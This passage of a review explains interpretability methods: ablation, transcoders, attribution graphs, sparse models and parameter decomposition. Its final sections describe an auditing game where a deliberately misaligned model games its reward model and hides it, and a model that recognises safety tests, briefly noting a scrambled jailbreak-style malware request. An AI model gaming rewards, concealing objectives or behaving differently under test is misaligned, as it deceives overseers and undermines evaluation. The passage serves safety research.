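Self-repair and redundancy make it risky to judge components one at a time. In the OR gate, ablating either A or B alone has no effect, so a method that ranks heads by their individual effects would discard both. The problem may also affect methods that measure each effect exactly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared ways of finding circuits. A method that measured the exact effect of each connection separately did best on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. On a small model with a known circuit, however, it scored 0.28, where random guessing scored 0.44 and a perfect method would score 1. Mueller and colleagues note that the effects of single connections may not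 predict the effect of removing many together, though they also ran this slow method on fewer examples.

### What to put in place of a removed part

Researchers can't simply remove an attention head from a model, because later components still need a value from it. Suppose a head outputs 5 for one name and 3 for another, and the next component subtracts 4 to get 1 or −1. Replacing the head's output with zero gives −4, which never occurs normally. Replacing it with the average gives 0. This removes the information about the name but keeps the constant that the next component subtracts. Replacing it with the output from a sentence with the other name gives a normal value that indicates the wrong name.

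Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results, so they used average activations over sentences with three different names. The averages preserved the information that some name should come next but removed the information about which name was repeated. This choice also determined what their circuit had to explain, because a head that only signalled that a name should come next could be left out without lowering the circuit's measured performance.

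The benchmark shows how much the choice of replacement values can affect a score. Mueller and colleagues measured the distance between circuit and model, averaged over circuits of different sizes, with 0 as the best score. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, one fast method scored 0.03 when it used values from a matched sentence to find important connections, 0.29 when it used average values, and 0.30 when it used values optimised to disrupt the model as little as possible. Random circuits scored 0.75.

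That makes matched sentences look far better, but the benchmark also uses them to test the circuits. On the model with a known circuit, where the researchers could check the answer directly, the order was reversed, with scores of 0.78 for averages, 0.77 for optimised values and 0.73 for matched sentences (higher is better here). Much of the advantage in GPT-2 small may therefore come from using the same kind of replacement to find and test the circuit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Miller and colleagues that found faithfulness scores highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation.

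Even with a fixed ablation, researchers use "faithful" in two senses. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. GPT-2 small has heads that push against the right name. Suppose the full model scores 3, the empty circuit scores 0, and a circuit without those negative heads scores 4. Then f is 1.33. This is a good result for someone looking for the parts that help with the task, but a poor one for someone explaining what the model does, who wants f to be 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores.

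Causal scrubbing is a stricter test, because it replaces values with ones from randomly chosen inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the change shouldn't matter. In the OR gate example, suppose that half of all sentences contain a repeated name. If you set B to zero, the circuit with only A is right on every sentence. Under causal scrubbing, B's value comes from a random sentence. A quarter of the time, that sentence has a repeated name and the current one doesn't, which makes the output wrong, so the test detects the missing head.

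The method also tests claims about parts inside the circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed that certain heads pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. The logit difference hardly changed when they gave these heads values from sentences with different names in the same positions, but it changed a lot when the values carried the wrong position. Causal scrubbing makes every such swap that the hypothesis allows, throughout the model, so small errors in the hypothesis can add up to a large loss of performance.

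### Reconstruction error

A circuit made of latents also lacks whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Researchers usually report this error as a percentage of the variance of the original activations, where 0% is perfect and 100% is no better than always guessing the average. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic got it down to about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model with 10 million latents, and to 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million.

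The error varies across inputs. Leask and colleagues found that it rises on text about concepts that the dictionary lacks, and it can be much larger on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the letters and capitals of the request, and the model refused. On the scrambled words, nearly everything their method found was error, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that the method will help someone investigating jailbreaks.

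Researchers can test how reconstruction errors affect a model's predictions by replacing its activations with the reconstructions and running it. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases, excluding tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence. Agreement on ordinary text is therefore probably higher. Errors also accumulate in this test, because each layer receives the flawed output of earlier layers.

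A larger reconstruction error doesn't always mean worse predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and passed their output through a trained linear map. The reconstruction error was considerably higher than with transcoders, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original ones. Adding further terms reduced the error without improving the predictions. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct apparently has little effect on the model's predictions.

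### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues designed attribution graphs to show how a model produces one next token from one prompt. They start by training a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. They then substitute these latents for the MLPs and call the result a replacement model.

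A replacement model that agrees with the original only half the time isn't a good guide to it, so researchers build a local version for each prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back in as constants. They also freeze the rescaling steps and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, at their values from the original run. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the latents are right, because the corrections would produce the same agreement even with a very bad transcoder.

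The graph has nodes for the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the errors. An edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another, and a latent's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs, so we can't use the graph to trace causes back past them.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes two scores that measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input edges that come from latents or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of paths from the tokens to the output that pass only through latents.

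Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets half of its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For the completeness score, the output is 80% explained with a weight of 1, and the latent is 50% explained with a weight of 0.8, so the weighted average is about 0.67. The completeness score is higher because it includes partial credit for a chain that traces back to an error node, and the replacement score doesn't.

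Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the scores with a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Latents | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for a single graph. The cross-layer version has a much higher replacement score than the other, although their completeness scores are almost the same. Shorter paths could explain the difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If 80% of the input at each step comes from latents or tokens, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. A graph with shorter paths can therefore have a higher replacement score even if none of its steps is more accurate.

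A whole graph is too big to read, so researchers prune it. For one prompt about an acronym, keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70. Ameisen and colleagues simplify further for the diagrams they publish, grouping related latents by hand and often leaving out routine ones, and they chose not to score these diagrams. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

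Graphs show only active latents, so they can also miss causes that depend on a latent being inactive. For example, a model may answer a question because something has switched off a latent that would have made it decline. Researchers can add such a latent to the graph if they already suspect it matters, but the method won't identify it for them.

To check the graphs against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents one at a time and measured the effects on later latents. The influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, averaged over 20 prompts. They note that some agreement is almost guaranteed, because once attention is frozen, fixed weights determine a latent's immediate effect on the next. A better test is whether the effects continue as predicted. One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original still moved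 in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. To change the model's answer, the researchers often had to push latents to negative values rather than set them to zero, and they suspect this is because the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

### Why attention went where it did

Freezing attention left a large gap in what the original graphs explained. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traced the answer to the earlier word "Sally", but didn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, which also explains little.

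In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to cover attention scores. To score how strongly one token attends to another, an attention head multiplies information from the first token (the query) with information from the second (the key). If an SAE splits each side into a sum of latents plus an error, the score becomes a sum of products. With two latents and an error on each side, four of the nine products involve only latents and five involve an error. The researchers looked for the largest products and calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

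For "Aunt Sally", the heads involved seemed to combine a rule that looks for any name with one that looks specifically for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the latent for aunt and uncle names from the key side, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to remove it in between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, and they suspect they needed this many because of self-repair. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

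In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" latent, and moving that latent to another option changed the model's choice. But Kamath and colleagues couldn't find out how the model had recognised the correct answer, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. The method also explains only the score for each pair of tokens. Tokens compete for attention, so a full explanation may also have to show why other tokens received less, which researchers still have to work out by hand. Another drawback is that the extension uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the steps through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

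### The right output from a different computation

A transcoder could have no error at all and still misdescribe the layer it imitates. Consider a layer with two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, so that it outputs (x, y). In the training data, usually only one of the inputs is above zero, but the pair (1, 1) is also common. A transcoder could learn these latents:

- ReLU(x − y), which writes (1, 0)
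- ReLU(y − x), which writes (0, 1)
- ReLU(x + y − 1), which writes (1, 1)

For the input (0.7, 0), only the first latent is active and the transcoder correctly outputs (0.7, 0). For (1, 1), only the third is active and the output is again correct. The transcoder therefore makes no errors on the training data, although no neuron in the layer detects the combination of x and y. Training favours this solution because one combined latent has a lower sparsity penalty than two separate ones, as with the "red square" latent. For (0.5, 0.5), which is outside the training data, the layer outputs (0.5, 0.5) but the transcoder outputs (0, 0).

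Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, because they can skip steps. Suppose a model receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1. Its first MLP determines whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second uses those two results to check whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder can learn a latent for the single input (1, 0, 1, 0):

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 1)

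This equals 1 on that input and 0 on the other fifteen, so the latent can write the correct output of both MLPs. Twelve such latents, one for each input on which at least one pair differs, reproduce both MLPs exactly with at most one active at a time. Following the model's own steps would take three active latents when both pairs differ, so sparsity again favours the wrong account.

If you change the first MLP's output so that a and b seem equal, the real model changes its answer but the replacement model doesn't, because its latent has already written the final result. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed at ICML 2026, demonstrates this kind of failure in a toy model with true-or-false inputs, where cross-layer transcoders rewrote a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. Such a shortcut would also raise the replacement score.

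It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt about capitals for which separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in the first layer. If the later layers only amplify the same signal, this is a helpful simplification. But the longer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other, which the shorter one omitted.

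Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a related problem in ordinary transcoders by comparing how a layer's output and its transcoder's output respond to small changes in the input. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nearly all of it came from latents that closely matched single neurons, and the remaining latents together reached only about 0.05. This test covers only very small changes, but it gives more direct evidence than reconstruction error that the transcoder computes its output differently from the layer.

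### Latents compared with neurons

If the most faithful latents are copies of neurons, researchers may not need the transcoder. In the later layers of the 13 transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, latents that match a single neuron account for around half or more of all latent activity, though they are rare in early layers. These neuron-like latents are more likely than others to reappear when training starts from a different random seed. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the ones involved in addition reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

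Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons were clearly worse than transcoders at both reconstruction and preserving predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result until they added the trained linear map, so the comparison depends heavily on whether neurons get this correction. They also counted a neuron's positive and negative values as separate units and kept only the strongest activations. These were about as easy to interpret as those of latents, while weaker activations of the same neurons were more mixed.

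Neurons still miss things that transcoders find. The best transcoder latent responded most strongly to the phrase itself for 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, whereas the best neuron almost never did. The researchers are unsure whether the model represents these phrases as separate concepts or the transcoder just found a common pattern in text.

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues gave a similar result for SAEs. It uses interchange interventions to test whether units carry a chosen variable. For the answer to a science question in Gemma 2 2B, SAE latents averaged 70% accuracy across layers, compared with 82% for the plain coordinates of the activations and 88% for directions the researchers fitted to the variable. For the continent of a city, the figures were 64%, 66% and 75%. The method can choose many coordinates at once, so these scores don't show that any one coordinate is a good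 unit. The benchmark also leaves out examples that the model gets wrong, so it can't show whether any of these units account for the model's mistakes.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the same benchmark. Participants improved circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Non-linear methods substantially improved results on finding variables, but those gains are hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues have shown that a sufficiently flexible map can find a variable that the model doesn't use.

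### Whether a single latent is necessary

Most of these tests change many units at once. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested individual latents that each respond to just one word and its variants, so the expected effect is clear. If a latent represents the word "river", removing its contribution should make the model less likely to output "river".

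Researchers tested latents from several SAE families in six language models. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating a latent that matched a word lowered that word's score (its logit) significantly more than ablating other latents of similar strength. But most of the effects were small. The average drop was 0.063 for ordinary nouns, which reduces the word's odds against a word with an unchanged score by about 6%. For numbers it was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41%. Only 13% of the noun latents changed the score by more than 0.1 in either direction. The results mostly show that these latents contribute reliably to the word's score, so "necessary" is a strong word for them.

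The effect of ablating a latent also depended on its layer. Ablating a latent in a late layer changed the output directly, while ablating one in an early layer caused more disruption in the layers between it and the output. Measuring only the final output would therefore underestimate the effect of early latents.

After the ablation, Cho and colleagues checked whether the rest of the activation at the same layer still favoured the word. For LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama models, the word's rank stayed within about twice its original value for 96% to 98% of latents. For the GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma 2, it did so for 62% to 71%. Differences between the models could account for this gap, but two SAE families also differed when Cho and colleagues compared latents for the same words in the same Gemma models. So if ablating a latent has little effect, the model may not need the concept,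 or the SAE may have left much of the concept in other latents or in its error.

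## Weight-sparse models and parameter decomposition

SAEs and transcoders use a second network to describe a trained one, and whatever the second network fails to reproduce is missing from the explanation. Researchers have tried to avoid this by training language models whose neurons and connections are simple enough to read, or by splitting an ordinary model's weights into pieces that sum to the original weights.

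### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe the OpenAI models that Leo Gao cites as progress towards full understanding. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places.

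The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they used an algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that could do it. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single coordinate of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a component reads or writes a single coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The algorithm held every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

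Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so most of that capacity goes unused when the nonzero weights are scattered. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser also reduces its ability, although wider models achieve better combinations of ability and circuit size.

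### Quotation marks and brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects that a string has begun, because it is positive for either type of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

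The main parts of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Only some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data. The explanation may therefore be complete for this task but not for everything the nodes do.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the context grows, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These predictions concerned the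 whole model on new kinds of input, which makes them better evidence than the circuit's size. The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability.

The researchers also reversed the usual test of a circuit by ablating only its nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact. The model did far worse on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient, at least when ablated nodes are replaced with averages. The circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test.

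### When pruning creates the circuit

A search for a small circuit can find a mechanism that the model doesn't contain. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with small models trained on English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, although the advantage was less consistent on one of the three tasks. Drori then gave the algorithm a nonsense task. The circuit had to produce "is" instead of "he" after a clause about a man, and "when" instead of "she" after a clause about a woman. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the sensible version of the task.

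Another test used sentences of the form "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged her", in which the pronoun should match the first name. The sentences used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name, which gives "him" when both names are female. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on them. Some nodes also changed their meaning. For example, one node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the original model.

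Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than using averages. Drori now thinks averages might have been more faithful, but they would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The results show that a small, readable circuit with a low loss may still be the wrong explanation, but they don't refute the bracket circuit, which made correct predictions about the unpruned model.

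A commenter who works on parameter decomposition offered a reason for this. In a large network, the algorithm can remove important nodes whose effects cancel out. If one node raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, although the model uses both. The commenter recommended removing random subsets of the nodes, or the subsets whose removal does the most damage.

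### Bridges to an existing model

Studying a sparse model explains only that model, while developers want to understand the dense models they already have. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, the researchers also run computations that start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other, and they penalise any difference from the dense model's normal output.

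They tested this on a four-layer dense model and two four-layer sparse models, each with its own bridges to the dense one. In the first sparse model, they found a coordinate that recorded the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. When they translated this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second sparse model, they made a similar change to a coordinate that tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon, but the effect was weaker.

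Both results show that a unit in a sparse model can help researchers steer a dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same mechanism, since an intervention can also work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition works directly on an existing dense model. Olah compares a model's activations to the contents of a computer's memory and its weights to the program, so it makes sense to look for mechanisms in the weights. Goodfire, the company behind the most recent version of the method, argues that researchers need to understand a model's computations and not only their inputs and outputs.

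Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the approach while at Apollo Research. They point out that a mechanism need not fit inside one neuron, attention head or layer. A model might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. If you write all the model's weights as one long vector, however, this fact could be a single vector that forms part of it. Subtracting that part should change the output when the model needs the fact and make no difference otherwise. Braun and colleagues want the parts, which they call components, to meet three conditions:

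- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns only behaviour.
- Minimality: the model needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little of the network's machinery as possible.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows how these conditions work. The weight matrix that writes the features into the two neurons has their directions as its columns:

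w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

You could split this matrix into two rows, one for each neuron. The rows add up to the matrix, but an input with only feature 2 needs both. You could also split it into three matrices, each keeping one column and setting the rest to zero. These also add up to the original, and an input with one feature needs only one of them. Each has rank one, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. The split into three features therefore meets the conditions better than the split into two neurons.

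Splitting the weights into components could also help with Bushnaq's animal example. One component could read the elephant direction and another the size direction, so we wouldn't have to express the activation as a sum of both.

### Two methods on toy models

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components with three loss terms. The faithfulness term is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. For the minimality term, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, runs the network with only the top k components, and penalises any change in the output. The simplicity term penalises components that have high-rank matrices or span many layers.

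Braun and colleagues tried this on Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, with five features in two dimensions. The method found one component for each feature, but it had serious practical problems, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Every component took up as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to guess k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to what a component does. The components also came out about 10% too small.

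Their replacement method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which researchers can later group into components. It also trains small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent stays as it is, while a removable one shrinks by a random amount. The loss has four terms:

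- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents
- the change in the model's output when every layer uses the randomly shrunken subcomponents
- the same change when only one layer at a time uses them
- a penalty on the importance values, since otherwise the method could call everything essential

Random shrinking exposes subcomponents whose effects cancel. If two subcomponents contribute 3 and −3, removing both leaves their sum unchanged, but multiplying them by 0.9 and 0.2 creates an error of 2.1, so the method has to treat both as important.

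Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey gave the method 20 subcomponents for the same five-feature model. Five of them matched the five columns almost exactly in direction and length, and the method shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

The right answer is less clear in another toy model, where 50 neurons approximate 100 functions. The first method split the MLP's output weights into about 100 components, one for each function. The second found 50 subcomponents that work together as a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure which answer to expect, but now think the first method's answer was wrong because k was badly chosen. Both methods aim to meet the same conditions, so meeting them approximately doesn't guarantee the right units.

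### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, keeps the random shrinking and adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging way to shrink the subcomponents labelled unimportant.

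Suppose 50 such subcomponents each raise a score by 0.1 and another 50 each lower it by 0.1. Shrinking all 100 by random amounts typically gives an error of about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. An adversary can remove only the 50 that lower the score, which gives an error of 5. The loss therefore has one term for random shrinking and one for the adversary. A third term penalises importance, and a fourth discourages subcomponents from being important on many inputs, which helps to separate unrelated mechanisms. A fifth keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights, and a leftover matrix for each weight matrix makes up any remaining difference.

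The researchers decomposed 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 had some importance at each token. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents in place, always without the leftover matrices:

| Subcomponents in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
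| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it reached the same loss. With only the important subcomponents, the model does about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training. In another study, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE gave a corresponding figure of 10%, but the two models differ too much for a close comparison.

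The subcomponents and the leftover matrices together equal the original weights, but the few hundred subcomponents that are supposed to explain a particular prediction don't fully account for it. Some combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are very important. After 20 steps of optimisation, the adversary's changes to these subcomponents moved the model's predictions by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no change. After 160 steps, they moved the predictions by 25.

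Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to resist the adversary better because this would let them combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the output on one prompt and another set explains it on a second prompt. If unimportant subcomponents are harmless in any combination, a model with both sets should work on both prompts, and researchers could build up an account of the whole model this way. But Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete resistance, because an adversary can also change the output by adding up tiny, accidental effects of unused circuits. They have no satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough.

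### Comparison with transcoders

Replacing all four MLPs with transcoders degraded the model's predictions more than using subcomponents at the same sparsity, under three different ways of counting active units. However, the subcomponents had been trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's output. When both methods were trained on the same objectives, the subcomponents no longer had a clear lead, though they still did better on objectives they hadn't been trained on.

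The decomposition had a clearer advantage on feature splitting. When it was made eight times larger, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the count used in this test, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Splitting a subcomponent into narrower ones would make them interfere with each other, because the model has to keep working when supposedly inactive subcomponents are partly switched on. This resistance to splitting removes one source of arbitrariness in the units, but it doesn't show that they are the model's own variables.

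### Whether people can read the units

Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick out which of five pieces of text did not activate a given subcomponent. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, the model did about as well with subcomponents as with latents from ordinary transcoders.

Subcomponents also revealed mechanisms that are spread across attention heads. In one layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing their interaction stopped this in all of those heads, so a researcher who studied the heads one by one would have mistaken this one mechanism for several.

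Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model describe those places. They then restored the weight only where the description applied. A description passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. Descriptions also had to work on new text. In the OpenAI model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, and in Drori's sparse model 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short description, and a description of when a weight matters doesn't fully explain what it does.

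Reading a whole circuit is harder. On "The princess lost her crown", the 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that give it 89.5% by themselves. They form two paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and one using the verb to predict a pronoun. But when an adversary could partly restore the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.05%. A circuit chosen to withstand the adversary had 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 44.3%. The researchers traced its two main paths, which nearly matched those in the small circuit, and didn't try to explain the rest.

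The small circuit is easy to read but leaves out most of what affects the answer. The large circuit is more complete, but nobody has fully explained it. Even the large circuit shows only how strongly each subcomponent influences others on this prompt, not the functions that connect them, so Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete.

They also edited the model through one subcomponent, which was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its output so that the model would produce a surprised face. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked a task that suited their method.

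### Prospects for larger models

Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones, and they found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope instead to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for circuits that also occur in the most advanced models. Or they could use bridges to study a large model on one important topic, such as deception. In a comment on Gao's forum post about the paper (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. He wrote that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

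The researchers who developed parameter decomposition are more optimistic. When they announced the 2026 results, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". But the model they had decomposed was only about half the size of GPT-2 small. Vigouroux and Sharkey write in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that large models would require vast computing power, making the attempt expensive and risky. They propose finding only the components that a model uses on chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large catch-all component. They have tested this on toy models and small transformers. This method could make detailed explanations practical for behaviour that researchers already want to study, but a mechanism that only matters on other inputs would stay in the catch-all component.

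## What incomplete units have revealed in practice

Researchers have decomposed the weights of only small language models, but they already use SAEs, attribution graphs and steering vectors to investigate commercial ones. These tools all leave out part of the model's computation, and the results so far show when the omission matters.

### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model that the organisers had deliberately misaligned. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, did whatever it predicted would score highly with its reward model, a separate model that grades a language model's answers during training. The organisers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores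 to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

In one experiment, teams that could use interpretability tools beat teams that couldn't. Nanda (2025), in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, praised the experiment but thought the comparison a bit unfair, because researchers had spent a year getting good at sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but had not put the same effort into debugging models from the outside. Researchers have since worked out how to achieve the winning teams' result without SAEs.

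The SAE's training data also matters. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it, and here those texts could include the invented documents. An SAE may then be little more than a complicated way to search the training data, and semantic search, which looks up passages by meaning, was a good baseline in this game. Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents, which succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents.

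In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer agent and an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE didn't reliably help, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The game is therefore good evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps auditors, but weaker evidence that latents help.

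### A model that recognises tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic examined whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised safety tests. Researchers already knew the model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes using an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On several sets of scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had grown most. For one set, the researchers measured their activity only on the prompts, so these latents couldn't just be responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

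To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from it at every token. They tried ten SAE latents and four contrast vectors. A contrast vector is the difference between the activations on two short prompts, such as one describing the Assistant as an AI being tested and one describing it as having a conversation.

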